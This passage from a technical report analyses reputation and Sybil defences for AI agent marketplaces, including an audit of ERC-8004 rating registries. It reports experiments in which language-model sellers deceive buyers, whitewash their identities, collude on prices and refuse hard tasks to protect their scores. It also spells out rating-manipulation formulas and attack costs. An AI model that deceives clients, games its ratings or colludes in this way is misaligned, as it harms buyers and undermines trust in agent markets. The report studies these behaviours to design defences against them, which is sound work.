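To destroy capacity between honest agents, an attacker first needs a link into the honest part of the network, which it can get only by paying an honest agent and rating it positively. AgentValve also limits each route to at most H links. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under this limit, the capacity an attacker destroys between honest agents is at most H − 1 times what it has paid them.

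For example, suppose the maximum is six links. The attacker buys a $10 service from an honest agent and rates it positively, which creates a $10 link. It then sends $10 through that agent and four other honest agents to an accomplice, and gives a negative rating. This destroys $10 on each of the four links between the five honest agents, or $40 in total. The second $10 stays within the attacker's group. The proven bound of $50 slightly overstates the damage here.

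The attacker's real cost may be much less than $10, because it received a service for the money and might get a refund. In a network built as the worst case, the damage reached the bound of 15 times the payment for routes of 16 links. In the Ethereum network, where narrow links limited the attack, the average damage peaked at 3.6 times the payment.

Losing a few links can disconnect many pairs in a young market. When Zhang and colleagues removed the most central link from the Ethereum network, 12% of connected pairs lost their connection. Removing the most central 1% of links cut off 36%, compared with 0.5% in an artificial network of 2,048 agents with more links per agent. An attacker can also block capacity without destroying any by repeatedly making payments and leaving them unrated until the deadline.

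### What AgentValve costs to use

A payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees when the client has a direct link to the provider, roughly three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. At the same prices, a rating adds $0.01 to $0.07. These costs are small for a $20 contract but not for a $0.50 page. A payment routed through eight links costs $0.11 to $0.56. Most payments in an established market could be direct, since 87% of payments in the Ethereum data followed an earlier one between the same two owners.

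Newcomers face a larger problem, because they may find no route at all. In the Ethereum network, a chain of links connected only 1.8% of possible payer and recipient pairs. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 connected pairs and tried payments of up to about $12. Half of the payments went through when routes could have up to ten links. Without help from a TrustRoot, around 1% of payments between randomly chosen pairs would therefore succeed. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents, all the sampled payments went through at the same settings, so the problem should shrink if a market becomes large and well connected.

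AgentValve also does not show the importer which agent translates best. A competent agent and an excellent one can have equal capacity, so the importer still needs a score based on the quality of each agent's work.

### One principal behind nine sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested what happens when a language model runs several seller identities. The researchers simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers over 50 rounds. A dishonest principal controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. All its cars were in poor condition, but its identities advertised them as better, each in a different style, such as formal, casual or technical. The researchers prescribed this fraud, so the experiment does not show whether a model would choose it by itself.

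In each round, a buyer saw up to five listings with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, and could bid on one car or pass. After buying a car, it could vote the seller up or down. A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among the last ten it received. When the reputation of one of the dishonest identities fell below 0.3, the principal replaced that identity with a new one that started at 0.8, a high initial score that made whitewashing easier.

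All the sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyers ran on one of three commercial models. With three fake sellers, the principal earned less than 5% of the market's revenue under every buyer model. With nine, it earned 10% to 17%, although it controlled three quarters of the sellers. Buyers avoided most of the bad cars, partly by buying less. Bids per round fell from about ten with three fake sellers to six with nine.

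Reputation could have helped the buyers more than it did, because honest sellers had almost perfect scores while fake ones fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. According to Karten and colleagues, the buyers did not use this difference systematically.

Buyers then received instructions, called the Skeptical Guardian, to compare the price with the usual range for the claimed quality, weigh the seller's reputation and consider their own past purchases. With six fake sellers and Gemini buyers, these instructions cut the principal's share of revenue by about 30%, while the amount of trading stayed about the same. On average, buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

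Training a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to act as a buyer raised its detection rate for fake sellers from 88% to 92%. It still bought from fake sellers 11% of the time. It also passed up many honest offers, as its purchase rate for honest sellers varied between 17% and 33% during training.

The fraud was probably easier to resist in this experiment than it would be in an open registry, because the fake sellers could not praise each other. Only buyers could vote, and only after a purchase. The experiment therefore tests whether buyers can recognise that many shopfronts have one owner, but not whether they can withstand fake ratings. Each setting also had only three runs.

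### Fees, stakes, verification and funding records

Rules that measure trust outward from a starting agent need a connected network, which a new market lacks. A market can also make fake identities more expensive or easier to detect, but each method burdens honest newcomers.

| Defence | What fifty fake identities require | Burden on an honest newcomer | Loss of privacy or openness |
|---|---|---|---|
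| Entry fee | fifty fees | pays before it has earned anything | excludes principals that cannot pay, but needs no names |
| Stake | fifty deposits | ties up money it may need | excludes principals without savings, and gives someone power to confiscate |
| Verified principals | fifty real or borrowed legal identities | has to provide documents and wait for approval | the verifier may learn who owns each agent, and can refuse applicants |
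| Detection by common funding | fifty sources of money that look unrelated | may come under suspicion because of strangers | analysts can link agents that a principal keeps separate |

A fee avoids one of Douceur's limits, because a principal cannot spend the same money on two identities. If a fraud earns $500 and needs fifty identities, the fee has to be more than $10 to make the fraud unprofitable, and an honest translator would then lose more than half the price of its first $20 job. AgentValve's fee is less of a burden because it depends on how much trust the newcomer wants, so a provider that starts with 50-cent pages can pay 50 cents.

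A stake deters fake identities much less than a fee of the same size, because the principal gets the stake back. If tying up money costs 5% a year, a $10 stake costs about 4 cents a month, and a one-month stake would have to be $2,400 to cost as much as a $10 fee. A smaller stake works only if someone can confiscate it, which requires proof that the identities belong to one principal or that one of them committed fraud. Douceur's result suggests that common ownership is hard to prove without an identity authority.

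Verification deals with Sybil identities most directly. A principal can still run fifty agents, but clients can see that they belong together and count their ratings of each other as self-praise. Verification also enables Shin and colleagues' method of choosing first between principals and then between agents. Principals can get around verification with borrowed identities or shell companies. With the blind signatures described earlier, the verifier does not need to know which agent belongs to whom, though honest companies with many agents remain a problem. If one organisation verifies everybody, the market again depends on a central authority that may make mistakes or exclude people.

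An analyst can look for fake identities without anyone's permission by checking which blockchain addresses share a source of funding. A new address normally needs money for transaction fees, so the analyst can look up who sent each address its first funds and group the addresses by sender. When applied to the ERC-8004 registries, this method flagged most raters as possible members of coordinated campaigns.

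A shared source of funds does not prove shared control. Thousands of unrelated customers may receive their first funds from the same exchange, and some platforms fund and register agents for their users. If analysts ignore exchanges to avoid accusing these customers, an attacker can avoid detection by funding each fake identity through an exchange. A market should therefore use common funding as a reason to reduce the weight of suspicious ratings or ask for more evidence, not to expel agents automatically. Even then, checking for common funding exposes connections that an honest principal may have good reason to hide. For example, a company may use separate agents to approach two competing suppliers.

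A market could let newcomers choose between verifying their identity and paying for starting trust. For example, each verified principal could receive $20 of starting trust free, but only once, however many agents it runs, while anonymous providers could buy the same amount for $20. An anonymous cheat would then have paid as much as it could steal with its starting trust. A verified cheat could still steal $20, but only once and under its own name.

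## Guarding against agents that exploit a good score

An agent can cheat without fake identities by exploiting a reputation it earned honestly. Suppose a provider has a score of 0.95 under a moving average that keeps 90% of the old score after each job. It accepts a $500 job, takes the payment and delivers nothing, and its score falls to 0.855. Eleven perfect $1 jobs then bring the score back above 0.95, and the provider can steal another $500.

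In each cycle, the provider satisfies 92% of its clients but delivers only 2% of the work by value. The score doesn't reflect this because a $1 job counts as much as a $500 one.

### Protecting large jobs

A market can weight each job by its price. If a $20 job replaces 10% of the old score, a $500 job counts as much as 25 such jobs, and failing it lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.07. Returning to 0.95 then takes about $555 of honest work, slightly more than the $500 the provider stole.

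The penalty hardly grows for larger thefts, because a score cannot fall below zero. After stealing $5,000, the provider would need about $569 of honest work to return to 0.95, or about $437 if it started again under a new name with a score of 0.5.

A Beta score weighted by value has no such ceiling. To return to 0.95, the provider must successfully complete work worth 19 times what it stole, or $9,500 in this example. But a theft barely lowers the score of an agent with a long record. If the provider has done $20,000 of successful work, stealing $500 lowers its score only from 0.95 to 0.93.

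Weighting by value heavily penalises honest mistakes on large jobs. Under the moving average, a careful translator's score also drops to 0.07 if it fails one $500 contract.

Another approach is to make trust harder to regain each time an agent loses it. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a malicious agent can exploit four older trust models indefinitely by alternating between good behaviour and cheating. No fixed cycle works forever against a fifth model, AER, because each cycle requires more good behaviour to regain the same trust. An honest agent that has made several mistakes would presumably face the same growing burden.

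An exposure limit restricts how much an agent can steal at once. Suppose a provider's unfinished jobs may be worth at most 10% of the work it has completed since its last failure. It then needs $5,000 of completed work before it can take a $500 job. If doing that job honestly would earn it a $100 profit, stealing the payment would earn it $400 more. The theft is worthwhile only if losing access to large jobs costs the provider less than $400 in future profit.

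The limit has to cover all of an agent's open jobs together. Otherwise the provider could accept ten $500 jobs on the same day and default on all of them before the first bad rating appears. The limit also prevents honest newcomers from taking large jobs, however good they are, and leaves clients with fewer candidates.

Delayed payment protects clients even from an agent that is about to leave the market and has no reason to protect its score. The client deposits the $500 with a neutral program, which pays the provider once the client accepts the work. A provider that delivers nothing is not paid, although one that delivers a plausible but faulty translation may be. If the provider's cost of capital is 5% a year, waiting thirty days for $500 costs it about $2. The greater danger to the provider is a client that keeps a good translation but refuses to accept it, so somebody has to settle disputes.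 Splitting the job into ten instalments limits either side's loss to about $50, but the client has to check the work ten times.

### Kerr and Cohen's test of five trust systems

Designers often test trust systems against sellers that cheat at random. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested five systems against sellers that cheat strategically. Their simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random on half their sales, and a third followed a cheating strategy. Buyers found out after 14 days whether they had been cheated, and always reported it truthfully. An honest seller made a 25% profit on each sale, while a cheating seller sent nothing and kept the full price.

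In Tran and Cohen's system, each buyer learns only from its own purchases. The Beta system pools everyone's reports. TRAVOS also uses the Beta distribution, but its buyers consult others only until they have enough experience of their own. In Yu and Singh's system, a buyer that lacks experience asks its neighbours in a network.

Kerr and Cohen's Basic Trunits works like an exposure limit. To make a sale, a seller must commit units of trust in proportion to the price, and the market holds them until the buyer reports. The seller gains units after an honest sale and loses the committed ones after a dishonest sale.

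The table shows the average cheat's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's. Above 100%, cheating pays better than honesty.

| System | Cheats at random | Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | Honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, then changes identity | Always cheats and keeps changing identity | Offers the same goods under many identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 146% | 139% | 5,573% | 332% |
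| Beta | 63% | 126% | 59% | 229% | 307% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% | 74% | 310% | 318% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% | 270% | 263% | 492% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% | 101% | 292% | 521% |

A seller can cheat only on large sales without changing identity, and this strategy did better than honest selling in every system except Basic Trunits. In Kerr and Cohen's tests, the other systems gave every sale equal weight. TRAVOS did worse than the Beta system, apparently because buyers using TRAVOS relied on their own good experience and ignored warnings from others.

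Basic Trunits has a weakness that Kerr and Cohen call "surplus trust". A seller whose business stays the same size keeps gaining units it does not need, and it can use them to cheat. If every honest $100 sale adds enough units to cover another $10, the seller can steal $100 after ten sales without reducing its normal business.

The cheats did not need to know which system they faced, because they could run several strategies at once under different identities. Doing so earned them between 2.9 and 68 times as much as honest sellers. Two thirds of the sellers in this market were cheats, which made honest ones harder to find, so the figures may be lower where cheating is rarer.

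### Traded ratings and false complaints

Two providers that often hire each other can agree to exchange top ratings. If a provider has one rating from each of 20 clients, averaging 70, ten ratings of 100 from its partner raise the average to 80. Both agents are real and the work may be too, so a search for fake identities finds nothing.

If the market averages each client's ratings first and counts every client once, the score rises only to 71.4. But a client that has bought fifty translations has no more influence than one that has bought a single page. A larger group can also get around the rule, because ten colluding agents count as ten clients.

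Most evidence on collusion between language models comes from simulated markets and concerns prices. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes an auction in which letting sellers exchange messages made collusion far more common. They colluded less when a regulator was watching and more when somebody in authority put them under pressure. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in agent commerce, argues that collusion is harder to detect when agents can arrange it in ordinary language. Reading an agent's written reasoning may not be enough. In another experiment the survey describes, the model whose reasoning was most faithful still kept prices above the competitive level.

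Rivals can also use false complaints to damage a provider's score. Under the unweighted moving average, a rival that buys ten $1 jobs and rates each one zero lowers the provider's score from 0.95 to 0.33. If the market weights jobs by value, the same ten jobs lower the score only to 0.90, and the rival must spend $200 to lower it to 0.33.

A market can let the provider answer a complaint by showing the file it delivered, though this is awkward when the contract is confidential. The market can also take a deposit from anyone who complains and keep it if a reviewer finds the complaint false, but an honest client that is unsure of its case may then decide not to complain.

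### Work that pleases the evaluator

A provider can raise its score by improving what clients notice while neglecting the rest. Suppose clients' models check a translation's layout, page count and fluency but not its legal terms. A provider that skips checking those terms might save $3 a job and still get the same ratings.

GPT-5.1 sellers behaved much like this in an experiment reported in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026). Each market had four sellers and four buyers, all using the same model, and lasted 16 rounds. A buyer had either a small or a large problem, and only the sellers knew which. The cheap repair cost a seller 2 and fixed only small problems. The expensive one cost 6 and fixed either kind. In the basic version, a seller could do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one.

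The buyers looked mainly at prices, so the sellers cut theirs. But the sellers planned to use the cheap repair on nearly every large problem unless their instructions told them to care about others.

Occasional expert reviews can make hidden shortcuts unprofitable. If a provider saves $3 by skipping the check but loses $60 in deposits and future work when an expert catches it, skipping becomes unprofitable once experts review more than 5% of jobs. At $15 per review, this costs about 75 cents a job. The provider must not be able to tell which jobs an expert will review, and the experts should vary so that it doesn't learn to write for one expert's taste.

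### Whether a threatened score changes behaviour

Most of these penalties rely on agents behaving better to protect their scores. But a language model may not connect a lost sale with something it did earlier, and if it behaves well, it may only be following its instructions.

Lei and colleagues simulated a market of GPT-4o sellers that shows how hard the two are to separate. They ran it five times, for ten rounds each. A high-quality product cost the seller $4 and sold for $8, and a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. Advertising a low-quality product as high-quality raised the seller's profit to $6, from the $4 earned on an honest high-quality sale, and left the buyer $4 worse off.

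The researchers looked for three strategies besides the plans to change identity and to cheat before ratings appear. Every seller chose to sell low quality when told to imagine that the current round was the last. Sellers chose to cut prices to gain a reputation quickly in 23.2% of cases and to cheat while ratings were delayed in 16.2%.

These figures overstate how far the sellers invented the strategies themselves, because each question described an exploit and offered it as one of two answers. The question about price cuts was about something sellers could not do, since the market fixed all prices. The sellers' actions are better evidence. Sellers reset their identities about 11 times per run, and in the main comparison 13% of the products sold were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality.

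The sellers cheated much less than the payoffs encouraged. Buyers bought everything regardless of ratings, so a seller could earn $54 a round by always cheating, compared with $16 by honestly selling only high-quality goods. Reputation may still have restrained the sellers, because their instructions mentioned that a higher rating might attract more buyers. But every version of the market had ratings, so the experiment cannot show their effect.

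Sellers also cheated less when the researchers posted messages about rising fees, a price war or debts in a channel where sellers could talk. These markets had 7 to 10 falsely advertised sales per run, compared with 46 in the market without the channel. Financial pressure should have encouraged cheating, so the sellers seem to have responded more to the wording or the setting than to the payoffs.

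Adding a deposit had a clearer effect, cutting falsely advertised sales from 46 to 14 per run. Sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, and a buyer could challenge the claim for $1. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss, so a false claim backed by a deposit earned less than honesty if buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims. However, buyers in this market always learned a product's true quality after purchase, whereas the importer could not learn the true quality of a legal translation.

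Erlei and Meub compared markets with reputation, where buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, to markets without it, where sellers' labels changed every round. Being recognisable made GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal about 6 percentage points less likely to plan the cheap repair for a large problem. It made no significant difference to sellers told to maximise their own payoff, and buyers did little to punish dishonest sellers. Telling sellers to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff, almost eliminated this kind of cheating.

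Instructions therefore mattered far more than reputation in this experiment, but the experiment was a weak test of a public score because each buyer knew only its own dealings and everyone knew which round was the last. In theory, purely self-interested sellers have no reason to build a reputation under those conditions.

### CARP and SPARC

A marketplace usually sees complaints rather than the truth about a product. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty called CARP that uses only complaints and the seller's current reputation:

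penalty = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ)

Here c sets the overall strength of the penalty. There is no penalty when the complaint rate is below τ, which was 7.5% in the experiments, because satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. The factor λ makes the penalty larger for trusted sellers, since Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise them less and so report fewer of their lies. With λ at 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same complaints as a seller with a reputation of zero.

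The tests of CARP used simulated markets of 30 sellers, with real product catalogues and four older models. Each seller knew some of a product's true features and could add others to the listing. In an earlier test, when sellers were under pressure to compete, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, even though their prompt told them to be honest.

CARP did not penalise sellers for occasional complaints, so honest sellers kept all their sales. They kept 96% under a moving average, the Beta rule or an alarm based on accumulated complaints, and 91% under a flat penalty. When CARP penalised occasional complaints too, honest sellers kept 89%. With every model, CARP had the lowest combined total of misled buyers and lost honest sales.

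All the sellers in that comparison also had SPARC, a note that appears in a seller's prompt after its reputation falls. It says that a recent change to the seller's listing is hurting its reputation and sales, and ends with the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round." In another version, the note stays in the prompt after the first fall.

To separate the effect of the penalty from that of the note, Yang and colleagues gave some sellers a neutral note of similar length in the same rounds. Without a penalty, the neutral note changed the share of false features by at most 4 percentage points, and adding the penalty made almost no further difference. With both the penalty and the lasting SPARC note, the share was 57 and 62 points lower in the two models that made the most false claims, and 17 and 34 points lower in the other two.

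Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, because the sellers lied when there was no penalty and stopped when lying lost them sales. But the penalty alone barely changed what they wrote. The sellers improved when a note ordered them to undo a change, which looks more like obedience to an instruction triggered by the penalty than self-interest. The researchers also report that a note shown every round made sellers honest even when there was no penalty for lying.

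The models did some of the reasoning themselves. The SPARC note does not mention honesty or identify which claim to remove, yet in 62% to 80% of cases the sellers' stated reasons linked their loss to a claim they had added. The experiment does not show that the incentive matters separately, because it had no sellers that received the note without a loss.

In an open market, the principal writes the provider's prompt, and a principal that profits from cheating will leave the note out. CARP can still protect buyers by sending them to other providers, even if the cheating provider keeps cheating.

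A cheating seller might also try to keep its complaints just below the forgiven rate. Models told to do this misjudged the limit, and 47% to 77% of their added features were false, so their reputations collapsed. They still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A seller that calculated the limit perfectly would keep its reputation but mislead only about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if satisfied buyers mistakenly complained four times as often.

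Coordinated false complaints are a more serious problem, because CARP allows only for random mistakes. Suppose c is 1 and an honest seller with a reputation of 0.9 normally gets complaints from 5% of buyers. A rival that makes 10% of the purchases and always complains raises the rate to 14.5%. The seller then loses about 0.30 of its reputation in one round, twice as much as a seller with a reputation of 0.3 would lose. Because CARP penalises trusted sellers more steeply, they are the most rewarding targets. Yang and colleagues leave collusion between sellers to future work.

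### Cooperation among agents that judge one another

The strongest reported effect of reputation on language models comes from *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Its system, RepuNet, has no central score. After each meeting, an agent writes an assessment of the other agent and of itself, decides whether to keep dealing with that agent, and may gossip about it.

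Ren and colleagues ran 20 agents, built on the older model GPT-4o mini, through three situations in which an agent can gain by acting selfishly. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both cheated. If only one cheated, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. In the second situation, agents chose whether to join an energy-saving scheme. In the third, one agent invested money with another, which could break its promise about how to divide the proceeds. The table shows the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds of five runs.

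| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Models from two other companies gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. Part of the effect may come from partner choice, because cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off those that cheated.

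The prompts may explain some of it too. Those printed in the 2025 version of *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* tell agents to judge reputation partly by "pro-sociality", defined as an inclination to help and cooperate. Agents also applied this standard to themselves. Agents with RepuNet therefore received regular reminders that cooperation is good, and agents without it did not. A fairer comparison would give both groups the reminders but let only one see reputations or choose partners by them.

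About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scheme was positive. If agents in a market are as reluctant to pass on bad news, a cheating agent could keep a good reputation for longer than its behaviour deserves, without colluding with anyone.

### Turning down hard tasks

An agent can protect its overall score by refusing hard jobs. Suppose half the contracts in a market are easy and half are hard. Agent F accepts everything, while agent G is worse than F at both kinds but accepts only easy ones.

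| Agent | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Tasks accepted | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 98% | 60% | all | 79% |
| G | 95% | 40% | easy only | 95% |

A client that has a hard contract and relies on the overall score will ask G first. A fairer score compares each result with the market's average for the same kind of task. If the averages are 95% for easy tasks and 45% for hard ones, F is 3 points above average on easy tasks and 15 on hard ones, or 9 overall, while G is average. However, somebody has to decide which tasks are hard, and a principal could raise its own agent's score by labelling easy tasks as hard and sending them to that agent.

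A market could also publish how many offers an agent refuses. It should not count refusals as failures, because a rival could then lower an agent's score by sending it impossible tasks. Clients also benefit when an agent refuses work it cannot do.

Heavier penalties for cheating make providers more likely to refuse hard jobs if the penalties also apply to honest failures. Suppose a hard job would earn a provider $5 but has a 30% chance of failing, and each failure costs the provider $20 in future work. The expected loss is $6, so the provider refuses the job. It still accepts an easy job with the same profit and a 2% chance of failure, because the expected loss is only 40 cents.

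When told to care only about fairness, recognisable sellers in Erlei and Meub's experiment planned the expensive repair for small problems about 22 percentage points more often than unrecognisable sellers did. This kind of caution avoids leaving a problem unsolved but can waste the buyer's money. The evidence is mixed, because the pattern reversed in markets where sellers had to charge for the repair they had actually done.

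A market can keep hard jobs worthwhile by reducing the penalty for a provider that admits before the deadline that it cannot finish and returns the payment. If an admitted failure costs $5 instead of $20, the expected loss on the hard job is $1.50 and the provider accepts it. The penalty should stay above zero. Otherwise the provider could accept jobs it has little chance of completing, and a client with a customs deadline would lose a day each time.

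## Auditing a live reputation registry

Researchers have studied most of the defences described so far only in theory or in simulations. Registries that follow the ERC-8004 standard have collected real ratings since January 2026 with almost no built-in defences. Xiong and colleagues audited them on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. Other auditors can use the same procedure on any public registry.

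### What ERC-8004 records

The standard defines three registries, which are programs on a blockchain that anyone can read.

The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token and stores a link to its registration file. The file describes the agent and lists the addresses of its services, such as its A2A agent card.

The reputation registry stores ratings. Quicknode (2026) lists what each one contains:

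- the agent's number and the rater's blockchain address
- a number, which may be negative and may have decimal places
- two tags, which the rater can choose freely
- the address of the service that the rating is about
- an optional link to a longer report, with a hash that reveals later changes to it.

The importer's agent could therefore record a rating of 85 with the tags "legal-translation" and "portuguese". The agent could later revoke it, and the translator could attach a reply.

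The validation registry is for independent checks of finished work. An agent names a validator and posts a hash of the work, and the validator responds with a score from 0 to 100. Singh explains in *What is ERC-8004?* (2026) that the validator might repeat the task with its own money at stake, or check a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output. But the designers withdrew this registry for revision, and Xiong and colleagues found no working copy on the main networks.

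ERC-8004 has no official reputation score. A built-in function returns the plain average of an agent's ratings from a list of raters, which the calling program must supply. The program can also restrict the average to one tag. The standard leaves it to outside services to choose trustworthy raters, detect Sybil identities and devise any better formula. It blocks ratings only from the agent's registered owner and authorised operators.

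### Checking that the agents exist

The first test covers the agents. Xiong and colleagues traced every change to each agent's link, then fetched the file it pointed to at the end of the period. Only 3% of identities on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed a service.

The researchers accepted a file as valid only if one of its fields matched the standard's wording exactly. Even if services listed in invalid files are included, the shares rise only to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%.

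Most valid files were on BNB Smart Chain, where 79% of identities had one, but few of these files listed a service and many were copies. Half of all agents with a usable description, 49,187 of them, were described with the same sentence, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation".

A listed service may also no longer work. ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, a page of live blockchain statistics, reports a test of 2,520 computers that host agents. On 2 December 2026, 369 of them (15%) returned a successful response.

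### Checking that ratings share a scale

An average makes sense only if the numbers measure the same thing. Xiong and colleagues grouped the 155,300 ratings by tag and compared the values within each group. The table shows some of the scales they found.

| Tag | Blockchain | Ratings | Values | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| personality | BNB Smart Chain | 5,309 | 65 to 95 | a score out of 100 |
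| risk-assessment | Base | 103 | 4.58 to 7.6 | a score out of 10 |
| miner-vouch | Base | 957 | always 1 | yes |
| trade | Base | 2,946 | always 0 | no |
| revenues | Base | 732 | 50 to 4,971 | income |
| review | Ethereum | 19 | 3 to 100 | some out of 5, some out of 100 |

Suppose an agent has a quality rating of 95, a vouch recorded as 1 and a reported income of 1,600. The average of these three values is about 565, which is meaningless. Higher values are also better for some measures, such as quality, and worse for others, such as response time.

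Restricting the average to one tag removes most of this confusion. But a 4 tagged "review" may still be a high score out of 5 or a very low one out of 100, because the registry does not record which scale the rater used.

The designers wanted this flexibility so that ratings could include measurements such as uptime. The flexibility also explains most of the odd values in the data. Of the 764 ratings above 100 on Base, 730 had the "revenues" tag, so they look like ordinary reports of income rather than attempts to distort an average.

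### How easily a rating moves the score

A rater could still distort an average deliberately, because the registry accepts numbers up to 10³⁸ (a 1 followed by 38 zeros). If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating can move the average to any target t:

rating needed = (n + 1) × t − n × m

Suppose a translator has 20 ratings averaging 60, which add up to 1,200. For 21 ratings to average 90, they must add up to 1,890, so a single new rating of 690 is enough. A large negative rating can lower an average in the same way. The most-rated agent in the audit had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

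Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 prevents this but still allows an attacker to add many top ratings. The number needed is:

number of 100s needed = n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

For the translator, this is 20 × 30 / 10, or 60 ratings. The median fee for a rating on Base was $0.0027, so the attack costs about $0.16 there, compared with about $0.25 on BNB Smart Chain and $3.30 on Ethereum. The attacker can submit all 60 ratings from one address, because an address can rate the same agent repeatedly. One address on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

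Most agents in the registries are much easier to promote than this translator, because they have few ratings. An agent with two ratings averaging 85 needs only one rating of 100 to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues applied the second formula to tags that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100. On all three blockchains, the median agent needed one extra rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

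A median is harder to move with a single extreme number. It is the middle value when the ratings are in order, or the average of the middle two when there is an even number of ratings. If all 20 of the translator's ratings are 60, adding a 690 leaves the median at 60. The table compares how many false ratings an attacker needs when all 20 honest ratings are the same.

| Attack | Mean without limits | Mean of ratings from 0 to 100 | Median |
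|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a score from 60 to at least 90 | 1 | 60 | 21 |
| Lower a score from 95 to below 90 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

The median protects a good agent from a rival much better than the limited mean does. But it makes promoting a mediocre agent cheaper, since 21 false ratings cost about 6 cents on Base. The median is a false rating once false ratings outnumber honest ones, so it offers little protection to an agent with two honest ratings.

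### Looking for evidence of real work

The next step is to check whether raters hired the agent before rating it. A rater can add a payment record or a task number to the longer report, but the registry does not require or check either. Xiong and colleagues opened the reports and found neither kind of evidence for 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all of those on BNB Smart Chain.

Raters might have left out the evidence, so the researchers also searched Base for transfers of the stablecoin USDC in the form that x402 payments use. Only 6.2% of raters had ever sent one, and those raters wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

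The search counted a rater's payment to anyone, not only to the rated agent, so some of the matched payments may have nothing to do with the rating. It also missed clients that used a free service, paid in another currency or paid from a second address, so some of the 94.9% of ratings without a matching payment may still describe real work.

The researchers could not match payments to particular agents because several agents may share a wallet, and some payments pass through an escrow account, which holds the money until the work is done. On Base, 669 ratings included an x402 payment code, and 668 of the codes led to one shared escrow account. The payments took place, but the transfers do not show which agents eventually received the money.

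### Comparing the price of a fake with its value

A registry might tolerate fake ratings if they cost more than a cheat could gain. To estimate the money at stake, Xiong and colleagues added up the x402 payments that agents on Base had received directly. They counted only payments to wallets that belonged to a single agent at the time.

Among agents with at least one such payment, the median total was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median is 259 times the $0.0027 fee for one rating, and the sixty-rating attack costs less than a quarter of the median.

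Past income is a rough measure of what an attacker could gain. It can overstate the gain, because a fake rating may bring in no customers and honest income has to cover the cost of doing the work. It can also understate it, because the totals leave out payments through escrow and a false score might win a $500 job for an agent that has never earned anything. The fee is so low that the conclusion probably holds despite these errors, but the small totals also suggest that few agents had much business to steal.

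### Raters with a common source of money

Xiong and colleagues used the method described earlier to group the raters by who had sent each address its first funds. If one address funded a second and the second funded a third, all three belonged to one group. The researchers also joined groups on different blockchains when they had the same funder.

They flagged raters that shared a source of funds, removed those raters' ratings and recalculated every score.

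| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in scores that lost some ratings | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, most rated agents would become newcomers again. Taking the median rating would not have helped there, because a large majority of ratings were flagged.

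These results raise suspicion but don't prove manipulation. Customers of one exchange can share a funder without knowing each other. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) from the list of funders, but they don't describe excluding exchanges, which often pay customers from ordinary wallets. On Base, 92.6% of ratings with a payment record came from flagged raters, the same share as for ratings without one. The raters may have paid for fake reviews, or a platform may have funded its real users' wallets.

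The raters' behaviour gives better evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the wallets made no transactions after that. Eighty independent customers would be unlikely to behave this way. The main method would have missed these wallets because it ignores funding from contracts. It can therefore miss real campaigns as well as flag innocent raters.

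A group on BNB Smart Chain is more ambiguous. Its 20 raters wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. The raters were almost certainly automated and related. But a principal trying to promote its own agents would probably give them more than 70, and removing flagged ratings on this blockchain usually raised scores. The group might be a testing service or an attempt to make the registry look busy.

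Inflation is clearest on Ethereum, where 81% of agents with a valid file and a listed service had ratings from flagged raters. Agents of this kind are the ones a client would be most likely to consider hiring. Among those with both flagged and other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered scores by a median of 15.9 points.

### A separate count on Ethereum

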